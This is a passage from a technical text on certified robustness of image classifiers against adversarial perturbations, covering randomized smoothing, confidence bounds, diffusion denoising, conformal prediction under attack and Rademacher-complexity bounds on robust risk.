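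No larger ℓ2 radius can be certified from p alone, because for every longer shift, some base classifier with the same p changes g's prediction. For a linear base classifier, R equals the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. The earlier linear model has w = (3, −4), a score of 3 and a distance of 0.6 to the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the noise adds a normal error with standard deviation 2.5 to the score, so p = Φ(1.2) ≈ 0.885 and R = 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6.

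For other models, g can be stable over a much larger distance than the certified radius. Suppose a model has one feature and returns B when that feature is between −0.6 and 0.6, and A otherwise. With σ = 1, g returns A everywhere, because the noisy input lands in that interval at most about 45% of the time. But at x = 0 only 55% of the votes are for A, so the certified radius is 0.12.

The result can also be stated as a Lipschitz bound. If P(x) is the probability that h returns A for noisy copies of x, then Φ⁻¹(P(x)) is (1/σ)-Lipschitz in ℓ2, however irregular h is. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, a probability that starts at p cannot fall to 0.5 within a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

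### Counting the votes

To certify an input, the program of Cohen and colleagues first runs h on 100 noisy copies and notes the most common class. It then draws 100,000 new copies, counts how many receive that class, and uses the count to compute a lower bound on p. If the bound exceeds one half, the program returns the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p), with the bound in place of p. Otherwise it abstains. The two samples have to be separate because the most common class in the first sample may owe its lead partly to chance, so its share of that sample would tend to overstate p. A wrong choice in the first round does not invalidate the certificate, and usually makes the program abstain.

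The lower bound comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, a method from 1934 for estimating the probability behind a series of yes-or-no results. The bound is the value of p at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability β. If all N copies vote for the same class, the chance of that result is pᴺ, so the bound is β^(1/N). With β = 0.001, unanimous votes give these radii:

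| Number of votes, all for one class | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Even a model that always returns A, whose true radius is infinite, cannot get a larger certificate than a unanimous vote allows. Each tenfold increase in the number of votes also adds less to the radius than the one before. Extra votes help less when the vote is not unanimous. If 99% of the votes agree, 1,000 votes give a radius of 1.98σ and 100,000 give 2.29σ, but the radius cannot exceed 2.33σ with any number of votes.

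### What the failure probability refers to

The failure probability β is the chance that the noise drawn for one input is unrepresentative enough to push the lower bound above the true p, not the chance that an attack succeeds. If the bound is valid, the certificate covers every shift within the radius. The stated radius may still be correct even if the bound is too high. The guarantee holds for any input, including one an attacker chose, provided the program draws the noise after the input is chosen.

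With β = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images could contain about ten false certificates on average, so Cohen and colleagues call their results "approximate" certified accuracy. They also give a formula that corrects for this. For 500 images with an observed certified accuracy of 49%, it gives a lower bound of 48.0% with 99.9% confidence. The correction accounts for errors in the votes on those 500 images, but not for how well they represent other images.

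### Cost and abstention

On a 2018 graphics card, certification with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network and 110 seconds per ImageNet image with the 50-layer ResNet-50. Predicting a class without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of images, mostly ones that g would have classified wrongly. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1% and was right 69% of the time.

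An attacker can exploit abstention even inside the certified radius. A shift slightly smaller than R cannot change g's answer, but it may leave the vote so close to even that a program with a limited number of copies keeps abstaining. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a clear majority instead of a bare one. By the same derivation, A keeps at least 60% of the votes within a radius of σ × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(0.6)), which is smaller than R by about 0.25σ. A system that must give an answer, such as one that steers a car, needs this stricter certificate.

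### The choice of σ

For a given p, the radius is proportional to σ. But more noise hides more of the image, so h makes more mistakes and p falls. A network trained without such noise classifies noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier on images with the same level of noise. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, with all accuracies in percent.

| σ | Unaltered images | Certified at 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | Largest possible radius |
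|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 | 3.81 |

The zeros follow from the limit of 3.81σ. One cannot pick the best σ for each input, because the theorem assumes the same σ at x and x + δ, and adding δ might change which σ is best.

On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unaltered images. At radius 1.0, certified accuracy was 37% and accuracy on unaltered images was 57%. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is only 22.4%, but it uses a single run per image.

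### Denoising before the vote

Training a new base classifier for every noise level takes a lot of compute and rules out using an existing model as it is. In 2020, Salman and colleagues put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so h can be the denoiser and the classifier together, and the certificate needs no new proof.

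In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps, so they are trained to denoise at every noise level. The input at each step is a mixture of √a times the image and √(1 − a) times standard noise, where a is smaller at noisier steps. Smoothing noise of level σ matches the step at which a = 1/(1 + σ²). For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8, so the program multiplies the noisy image by √0.8 and passes it to the model at that step. The model then estimates all the noise at once, because removing it step by step is slow and lets errors accumulate.

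In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) examine the error that remains after this single estimate. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between original and denoised images grew with σ. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, a mismatch called covariate shift.

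Carlini and colleagues had already improved results by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune it on especially difficult ones. For each training image, they draw random noise, change it slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on the result. They change the noise only during training. Certification still uses ordinary Gaussian noise, so the guarantee is unaffected.

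The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at four ℓ2 radii. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method, uses no denoiser and trains the base classifier on adversarial examples crafted to fool the smoothed classifier.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 |
| SmoothAdv | 74.9 | 63.4 | 51.9 | 39.6 |
| Diffusion denoiser, ordinary classifier | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 |
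| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

The new method leads at the two larger radii, by 2.7 and 3.8 points, while SmoothAdv is better at the smaller ones. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested on 500 images with 10,000 noisy copies each and took the figures for the older methods from the original papers. A difference of one or two points could therefore be due to chance or to differences in test conditions.

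On ImageNet, they used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 54% with the ordinary classifier, 59% with Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuning and 64% with the new method. At radius 3.0, the figures were 13%, 22% and 29%. The new method leads at every radius they report, but they used only 100 test images, so its five-point lead over fine-tuning at radius 1.0 is a difference of five images.

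*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lets the denoiser use the original image several times. The denoiser starts from pure noise, and each step moves the picture towards the input and then adds fresh noise. Each step therefore reveals something about the input, which an attacker may have altered. A result from differential privacy, the study of how much an output reveals about the data behind it, bounds the total. Steps with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on together reveal no more than a single step with noise σ, where 1/σ² is the sum of all the 1/σᵢ². For example, four steps at σ = 2 reveal no more than one step at σ = 1. The program stops using the input once the total reaches a limit fixed in advance, so the usual radius formula still applies.

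The gains so far are small. Shpilevskiy and colleagues report certified accuracy only at radius 0, where a certificate shows just that the correct class has a majority. On 250 ImageNet images with σ = 1.5, their best version reached 46.8%, compared with 38.4% for the method of Carlini and colleagues. But DensePure, an earlier method that also denoises in several steps and takes repeated votes, reached 45.6%, a difference of three images. With σ = 1.0, the simpler method of Carlini and colleagues was the best, at 62.0%.

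### The limit in high dimensions

Smoothing is less suited to ℓ∞ attackers. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers an ℓ∞ ball of radius only R/√d. To cover the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, R must be 1.74, which requires σ to be at least 0.46 even if all 100,000 votes agree. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so R must be 12.2 and σ at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range of brightness.

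Changing the noise distribution does not solve the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved that, for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each feature, the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) when p is above 2. For ℓ∞ this rate is 1/√d. Gaussian noise already achieves it. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) studied any noise distribution that gives robustness for every base classifier. They showed that, for an ℓ∞ radius ε and a fixed gap between the top two classes, the noise variance must grow at least in proportion to dε² for 99% of the features.

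Blum and colleagues' conclusion that the noise must eventually drown out the image does not follow if the extra pixels only show the same picture at a higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image and divides the noise level by 4. The larger image can therefore tolerate about four times the noise, which makes R four times as large. Since √d is also four times as large, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The limit is more serious when the additional features contain details that the classifier needs.

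*Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) contrasts the length of the noise vector, about σ√d in dimension d, with the certified ℓ2 radius, which is at most about 4σ. For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5, the noise vector's length is about 194 and the radius is at most about 2. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius that contains the factor 1/√d and concludes that the radius shrinks as d grows. But for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the other factor in the bound grows like σ√d, so the bound stays near 5σ.

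These limits apply to what the votes can prove, and the smoothed classifier may be far more robust than its certificate. The impossibility result in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) covers only methods that use nothing but the probability of a correct answer under noise, and the paper suggests collecting more information about the base classifier. Double sampling does this by also counting votes under a second noise distribution. According to the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), it can certify ℓ2 radii that grow as √d. An ℓ2 radius that grows at this rate gives an ℓ∞ radius that does not shrink as d increases. Interval and linear bounds also avoid the limit, because they use the network's weights.

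For small ℓ∞ balls on small images, noise is still competitive. The 62.8% that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also holds at an ℓ∞ radius of 2.3/255, and is close to the 64.4% that the SABR network certifies at 2/255. At 8/255, noise does worse than networks trained with interval bounds, which certify about 35%. The best classifier in Cohen and colleagues' table certifies only 14% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which is too small to cover the 8/255 ball.

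### Smoothing a representation instead of a class

Many vision systems contain an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector called a representation, which other programs use to search for images or describe them. An encoder does not output classes, so there is nothing to vote on. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, instead average the representations of many noisy copies of an image and bound how much an attacker can change the average's direction. They measure the change by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The "features" in the title are the encoder's outputs, not the input features that the attacker changes.

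Let f(x) be the encoder's output, scaled to length 1, and F(x) the average of f over noisy copies of x. The average cosine similarity between f(x) and the representations of the noisy copies is a number C, and S = (1 + C)/2 converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The score takes the place of p. For every shift of ℓ2 size up to ε,

cosine similarity of F(x + δ) and f(x) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

provided that Φ⁻¹(S) is greater than ε/σ. The Lipschitz property described earlier holds for any quantity between 0 and 1, not only for the probability of a class, so the score at x + δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a lower bound on the dot product of F(x + δ) and f(x). The average of unit vectors has length at most 1, so when the dot product is positive, the cosine similarity is at least as large. If C = 0.9, then S = 0.95, and with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25 the similarity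 stays above about 0.75.

Xia and colleagues tested three encoders, CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, on 2,500 images from 50 ImageNet classes. With σ = 0.5, none of the unmodified encoders had a guaranteed similarity above 0.5 for any image at ε = 0.5. They then added a denoiser before each encoder and a small network after it to correct the representation. This raised the share of images with that guarantee to 37.2% for CLIP, 56.4% for SigLIP 2 and 22.0% for EVA-CLIP.

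They estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies per image. A strict certificate needs a lower confidence bound on S, just as it does on p. The Clopper–Pearson interval does not apply because similarities are not yes-or-no votes. Hoeffding's inequality works for any average of numbers between 0 and 1, and at β = 0.001 it would subtract about 0.019 from the estimate. In the example above, this would reduce the guaranteed similarity from 0.75 to about 0.68.

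A bound on similarity can also guarantee the predicted class when the classifier picks the class whose fixed vector is most similar to the representation. The prediction cannot change until the representation has turned far enough to be equally similar to another class's vector. On the same 50 classes, with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.5, this method certified 81.3% of images for SigLIP 2, and ordinary smoothing certified 80.9%. At ε = 1, this method certified 64.0% and ordinary smoothing 67.6%.

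Matching photographs to captions was much harder because many captions have similar meanings and so lie close together. With σ = 0.125, SigLIP 2 ranked a correct caption first for 67.7% of unaltered images, but a correct top caption was certified for 32.4% of images at ε = 0.125 and 4.8% at ε = 0.375.

For systems that write free text, the certificate covers only the encoder. Xia and colleagues put a smoothed encoder into LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, and attacked it with ℓ∞ shifts of up to 16/255. Under the attack that hurt the unprotected model most, smoothing raised accuracy on an image classification task from 3.8% to 87.2%. This result was measured in testing and is not guaranteed, because such a shift on a 224 × 224 image can have an ℓ2 size of about 24, far outside the certified radii.

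## From certified test inputs to unseen inputs

A certified accuracy of 60% on the CIFAR-10 test set means that, for 6,000 of the 10,000 photographs, the network's classification is correct and a program has proved it robust. For the photographs that the network will receive next, which matter more to users, 60% is only an estimate, and another 10,000 test photographs would have given a slightly different figure. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (2022) notes that any figure computed from a data set comes with "no deterministic guarantees" because the data cannot cover every possible input. A statistical guarantee is still possible if the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as future inputs.

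### A lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality

Let C be the probability that the model classifies a fresh example correctly and the certifier proves it stable at radius ε. Record a 1 for each test example that meets both conditions and a 0 for each that does not. The average of these n numbers is the certified accuracy Ĉ on the test set. If the developers fixed the model and ε before seeing the test data, the numbers are independent and each has mean C. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the chance that the average is much too high:

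probability that Ĉ − C ≥ t is at most exp(−2nt²)

*MACER* (2020), a training method for smoothed classifiers, uses this inequality to bound average scores over noisy copies. Setting the right-hand side to β and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − β,

C ≥ Ĉ − √(ln(1/β) / (2n))

For a certified accuracy of 60% and β = 0.05, the lower bound is about 58.8% with 10,000 test inputs and 54.5% with 500. Every input that counts towards C is classified correctly and stably, so the robust risk under the 0-1 loss is at most 41.2% with 10,000 test inputs. The formula does not include the size of the network because the test data had no influence on the network, an advantage that bounds computed from the training data lack.

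*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the same inequality to decide how many inputs to sample. The number grows with 1/t², so a gap t of one percentage point requires about 15,000 inputs, and half a point requires 60,000. With a small test set, the rate guaranteed on new inputs is therefore much lower than the rate measured on the test set. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 64% of 100 ImageNet images at radius 1.0, which would guarantee only about 52% on new images even if they had fixed everything in advance.

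Hoeffding's inequality gives slightly loose bounds here. The Clopper–Pearson interval, used earlier for noisy vote counts, uses the exact distribution of a count and raises the two lower bounds to about 59.2% and 56%.

If the model stays the same, choosing ε after seeing the results does not weaken the bound. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, in the sharp form that Massart proved in 1990, gives the same gap for all radii at once as Hoeffding's inequality gives for one. But many methods train a separate network for each radius, so choosing a radius also means choosing a model, which the inequality does not cover.

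Independence can also fail. Suppose 10,000 network flows come from 50 machines, 200 from each, and flows from the same machine resemble each other. Only the machines are then independent draws, so n is 50 and the gap grows from 1.2 points to 17.

### Choosing a model on the test set

A developer who compares several models on the test set and keeps the best tends to pick one that scored above its true accuracy by chance. Suppose 100 models each have a true certified accuracy of 60%. On 500 test inputs, a model's score typically differs from 60% by about 2 points. If the models' scores were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 65%.

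The chance that at least one of k models overshoots by t is at most k times the chance for a single model. The bound therefore holds for whichever model the developer picks if ln(k/β) replaces ln(1/β):

C ≥ Ĉ − √(ln(k/β) / (2n))

The table shows the resulting lower bounds, in percent, when the chosen model has a certified accuracy of 60% on the test set and β is 0.05.

| Models compared | 10,000 test inputs | 500 test inputs |
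|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8 | 54.5 |
| 10 | 58.4 | 52.7 |
| 100 | 58.1 | 51.3 |
| 1,000 | 57.8 | 50.0 |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of k, testing many models lowers the bound only slightly, provided the developer chose all k models before seeing any test results. Many automatic searches use earlier results to choose later settings. A test on 10,000 inputs has 10,001 possible results, so the tenth model could be any of 10,001⁹ candidates, and k must include them all. In this worst case, the bound drops to 53.4% for the tenth model and 38.6% for the hundredth. Real searches probably overfit far less, but that can't be proved with this formula.

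It is safer to choose the model on one half of the test set and compute the bound on the other half. The bound then uses 5,000 inputs, and the guarantee is 58.3% no matter how the model was chosen on the first half. At the same observed accuracy, splitting gives a better bound than the formula for k models whenever k is greater than 1/β, which is 20 here. Public test sets are harder to protect, because researchers choose which published methods to build on partly by their results on the same images.

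### Adding the failure probability of noise-based certificates

Certificates computed from random noise can be false, so Ĉ may count some inputs that are not both correctly classified and provably stable at radius ε. Let β₀ be the failure probability of one certificate, for example 0.001. The program counts each such input with probability at most β₀, so the expected share of counted inputs is at most β₀ above the share that meets both conditions. Subtracting 0.001 lowers the bound from 58.8% to 58.7%. The confidence stays at 95% because Hoeffding's inequality already covers the randomness in both the inputs and the noise.

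Some users may want all the certificates on the test set to be correct at once. Their failure probabilities then add up, and β₀ = 0.001 is far too large for 10,000 certificates. With β₀ = 10⁻⁶, the total is 1%, and the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify falls only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The total also has to cover every estimate within a certificate, so *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026), which bounds each class's score separately, divides the failure probability among the classes.

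*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a similar bound for random perturbations, but multiplies the Hoeffding bound by one minus the per-example failure probability. That would be wrong for noise-based certificates against an attacker. If no input were truly stable, the program could still falsely certify 0.1% of them. Subtracting β₀ accounts for these false certificates, unlike multiplying by 0.999.

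### Certifying inputs as they arrive

A lower bound of 58.8% leaves up to 41.2% of future inputs without a proof and does not identify them. They could include every input from one class. A developer also cannot certify all inputs in advance, because any classifier that predicts more than one class has inputs next to a decision boundary.

An operator can run the certifier on each input when it arrives and abstain if there is no proof of robustness. The reply to Cullen and colleagues showed that if the attacker can perturb an input by at most ε, a certificate of radius ε at the received input guarantees that the attack did not change the prediction.

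Attackers can still force the system to abstain. With Lipschitz certificates, a shift of size ε reduces the certified radius by at most ε, and the certifier approves an input only if its radius is at least ε. Approval of an attacked input is therefore guaranteed only if the original input had a radius of at least 2ε. The same holds for Gaussian smoothing, apart from sampling error in the votes. The largest LipNeXt model certifies 81.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. Against an attacker limited to 36/255, at least 81.7% of the predictions stay correct, but the certifier is guaranteed to approve only 68.6%.

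The computation must also be repeated for every input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports that smoothing on ImageNet needed 2,000 runs of a ResNet-50 per image and approved 70.1% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. The paper's own approval rule needed 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the class, and approved 56.1%. Its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%, within the permitted 5%. Applying smoothing only to the images this rule rejected took an average of 829 runs per image and approved 72.4%, slightly more than smoothing alone because some of these approvals are unproven.

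The permitted 5% is valid if all the certificates used to tune the rule are correct. Allowing for their 0.1% failure probability raises it to 5.1%. The tuning inputs must also be separate from the training data, because a model can behave differently on examples it was trained on.

### Conformal prediction

A certifier can only approve or reject the model's single answer. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true label. It works with any model and needs only a calibration sample of n labelled examples not used in training.

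The method uses a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly, such as one minus the model's probability for y. It computes the true label's score for each of the n calibration examples and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For a permitted miss rate α, the threshold q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new input x, the prediction set contains every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

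Suppose the nine calibration scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41 and 0.74, and α is 0.2. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth-smallest score, 0.41. If the model gives a new image probabilities of 0.62 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.08 for fox, their scores are 0.38, 0.70 and 0.92. The set contains only "cat" because the other two scores are above 0.41.

Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label. If the new example is exchangeable with the calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. The score is at most q if it is among the eight lowest, which has a probability of 80%. The same argument gives a coverage of at least 1 − α for any n and any model. A poor model has the same guarantee as a good one but needs larger sets.

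This coverage is an average over inputs and calibration samples. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) notes that the coverage for one fixed calibration sample follows a beta distribution under mild assumptions. With 100 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the standard deviation of this coverage is about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky calibration sample may give only 85% coverage.

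### Enlarging the set to cover an attack

An attacker can make the true label's score rise above q and so remove it from the set. Let Δ be the most that any allowed shift can change a score. If the true label y was in the set for the original input x, then s(x, y) ≤ q, and after the shift

s(x + δ, y) ≤ s(x, y) + Δ ≤ q + Δ

The robust set therefore contains every label whose score at the received input is at most q + Δ. It includes the true label whenever the ordinary set for the original input does, so its coverage under attack is also at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model and the calibration data. In the example, if Δ is 0.3 and the received image has the probabilities above, the threshold rises to 0.71 and the set becomes {cat, dog}.

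Any technique that bounds the scores can supply Δ. Gendler and colleagues introduced robust conformal prediction in 2021 with a smoothed score that is (1/σ)-Lipschitz, so Δ is ε/σ, as *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains. They did not correct for the error from estimating the score with a finite number of noisy copies of the input. According to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024), a corrected version often returns sets too large to be useful. That paper instead bounds the scores with layer-by-layer verifiers, which work for several norms but not for very large networks.

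### A Lipschitz network compared with smoothing

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, compute Δ from the Lipschitz constant. Their networks have L = 1 in ℓ2, and the score for label y passes the network's output for y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function from 0 to 1:

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((h(x)_y − b) / T)

The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so an attack can change the score by at most Δ = ε/(4T). With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, for example, Δ is 0.05. Finding Δ requires no extra runs of the network.

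The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, with a target coverage of 90%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, the robust sets contained 1.72 labels on average and included the true label for 94.9% of test images. With the more common softmax score, the sets averaged 2.38 labels, probably because the bound must allow for all the other classes' outputs falling at the same time.

The ImageNet comparison with CAS, a smoothing method from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024), used ε = 0.02 and 1,024 noisy copies per image.

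| Method | Average set size (1,000 classes) | Coverage (%) | Images used | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 7.92 |
| Lipschitz network | 111 | 97.4 | 50,000 | 0.012 |

CAS returned every label for every image, which is valid but useless. The Lipschitz method's sets averaged 118.5 labels on a sample of 500 images, so the difference in sample size does not explain the result. Still, 111 labels is a long list for such weak protection. The radius is about a seventh of 36/255, the smallest radius commonly used for Lipschitz networks, and allows one colour value to change by five levels out of 255.

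The comparison also does not show that smoothing fails on ImageNet in general. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, likewise found that CAS returns all the labels there at 90% coverage, even with 2,000 copies and a network trained on noisy images. They suspect that the cause is the correction for sampling error, which has to hold for every class at once. With a total failure probability of 1%, 200 calibration examples and 1,000 classes, the failure probability allowed for each estimate is only about 8 in a million. The target coverage also has to rise from 90% to 91% to offset the 1%.

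BinCP replaces the average score with the share of noisy copies whose score passes a threshold. This turns the scores into yes-or-no results, for which the Clopper–Pearson interval gives tighter bounds. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies were enough for small prediction sets, whereas CAS needed around 2,000.

Zargarbashi and colleagues need only one noisy copy of each input because they bound the coverage instead of each score. If coverage is p on unaltered inputs with noise, it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) under attack. For 90% coverage under attack at ε = 0.25 with σ = 0.5, calibrating for 96.3% is enough. On ImageNet, with a diffusion denoiser and a large vision transformer, they estimate that 5,000 images take under 3 minutes, compared with almost 6 hours for BinCP with 128 copies. However, the prediction set for a given image varies more with the noise, and the guarantee holds only if the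 attacker doesn't know the noise in advance.

On CIFAR-10, the reported sets for smoothing are smaller than those for the Lipschitz method at the small radii used to test the Lipschitz method. But the smoothing experiments used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, so part of the gain may come from the model. For now, smoothing seems the better choice at radii such as 0.25. The Lipschitz method gives repeatable sets with almost no extra computation, but it is limited to ℓ2 and to networks with a known, small Lipschitz constant.

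### Measuring ordinary sets under attack

Some users may prefer to keep the smaller ordinary sets and find out how much coverage they could lose under attack. Massena and colleagues count the examples in a separate evaluation sample whose true label would stay in the ordinary set even if its score rose by Δ, then apply an exact binomial bound to the count. The result holds for the user's own calibration sample and for all radii at once, with probability at least 1 − β. Their proof includes a correction of one over the size of the evaluation sample that their main theorem omits, but with 5,000 examples this is only 0.02 percentage points.

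The separate sample is necessary. Gendler and colleagues had published a similar guarantee that used only the calibration data, but Massena and colleagues found a mistake in its proof, which applied a lemma for fixed numbers to a number computed from the calibration data. They describe this as a kind of overfitting. It resembles using a test set to choose a model and then reporting the model's accuracy on that same set. The paper that introduced CAS had repeated the mistake.

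### When deployment data come from another distribution

Suppose half the test images show daytime scenes, of which the certifier approves 85%, and half show night scenes, of which it approves 35%. Certified accuracy is 60%. If 90% of the images in deployment show night scenes, certified accuracy falls to 40%, far below the 58.8% lower bound that Hoeffding's inequality guaranteed for the original mixture. The proofs for individual images are still valid. An operator who runs the certifier on each input will see the approval rate fall, even without labels.

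Conformal coverage fails in the same way but is harder to monitor, because measuring the drop requires the true labels. If coverage is 96% by day and 84% at night, the average is 90% for the original mixture and 85.2% for the new one. Adding Δ to the threshold doesn't help in general, because it allows only for shifts of up to ε from inputs that follow the original distribution, and a new camera could change every image by much more. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski list the lack of a link between robustness to input shifts and robustness to distribution shifts as a limitation of their method.

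Recalibrating on recent data can restore the guarantee for the new distribution. Conformal prediction needs labelled examples for this, while the approval rule in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* needs only unlabelled inputs and a run of the full certifier on each. Both methods assume that the attacker does not control which clean inputs arrive, but a spammer who writes every message from scratch does, and can change the distribution again after each recalibration.

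## Bounds on robust risk from the training data and the model class

Hoeffding's inequality fails on the training data, because training picks a model that does well on those examples. A uniform convergence bound still holds, because it covers every model in a class at once, including whichever one training picks. The class contains every function that training could produce, such as all the functions a network can compute with different weights.

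The simplest bound is the earlier one for k models, where k is the size of the class. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 training examples, the term √(ln(k/β)/(2n)) is then about 15. Risk can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative. Better bounds replace the number of models with a measure of how differently they can behave on the data.

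### How well a class can fit random signs

Rademacher complexity is one such measure. Give each training example a random sign s_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then find the model whose losses match the signs best, with high losses where the sign is positive and low ones where it is negative:

Rad = E over signs of [ max over h in the class of (1/n) × sum of s_i × ℓ(h(x_i), y_i) ]

A class with only one model has a complexity of zero, because the signs cancel on average. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − β, every model in the class satisfies

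R(h) ≤ average training loss + 2 × Rad + 3 × √(ln(2/β) / (2n))

The proof compares the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the difference between the two average losses behaves like a sum with random signs. Each sample contributes one Rad term to the bound. With 50,000 examples and β = 0.05, the last term is only 0.018, so the complexity usually determines whether the bound is useful. If a class contains, for every subset of the examples, a model that misclassifies exactly that subset, its complexity under the 0-1 loss is 1/2 and the bound is at least 1, however low the training loss is.

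Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, replace the ordinary loss with the robust loss in the Rademacher generalization theorem, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1. The theorem then bounds the robust risk by the average robust loss on the training data plus the complexity of the robust losses. For a network, the bound remains valid if the robust training loss is replaced by a certifier's upper limit, but not necessarily if it is estimated with an attack, which may underestimate it.

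### Linear classifiers under an ℓ∞ attack

For linear classifiers, the increase in complexity has a short derivation. Let the two classes be y = 1 and y = −1, and let the class contain all weight vectors with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the signed score y(w·x) by exactly ε‖w‖₁. In the randomly signed average, this contributes −ε‖w‖₁ times the average sign, whose expected size is at most 1/√n. Therefore

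Rad of attacked scores ≤ Rad of ordinary scores + ε × (largest ‖w‖₁ in the class) / √n

The largest possible ‖w‖₁ is W × d^(1 − 1/p), which occurs when all the weights have the same size. It equals W√d if the class limits the ℓ2 norm of the weights, and W if it limits their ℓ1 norm.

Yin and colleagues also prove a lower bound: the complexity under attack is at least the ordinary complexity and at least a fixed fraction of the added term. One step of their proof treats an inequality as an equality, but correcting it only halves that fraction. The added term must therefore grow with the dimension unless p = 1. Against an ℓ2 attacker, the same derivation gives an added term of only εW/√n when the ℓ2 norm of the weights is limited, so the growth comes from combining an ℓ∞ attack with a limit on an ℓp norm of the weights where p > 1.

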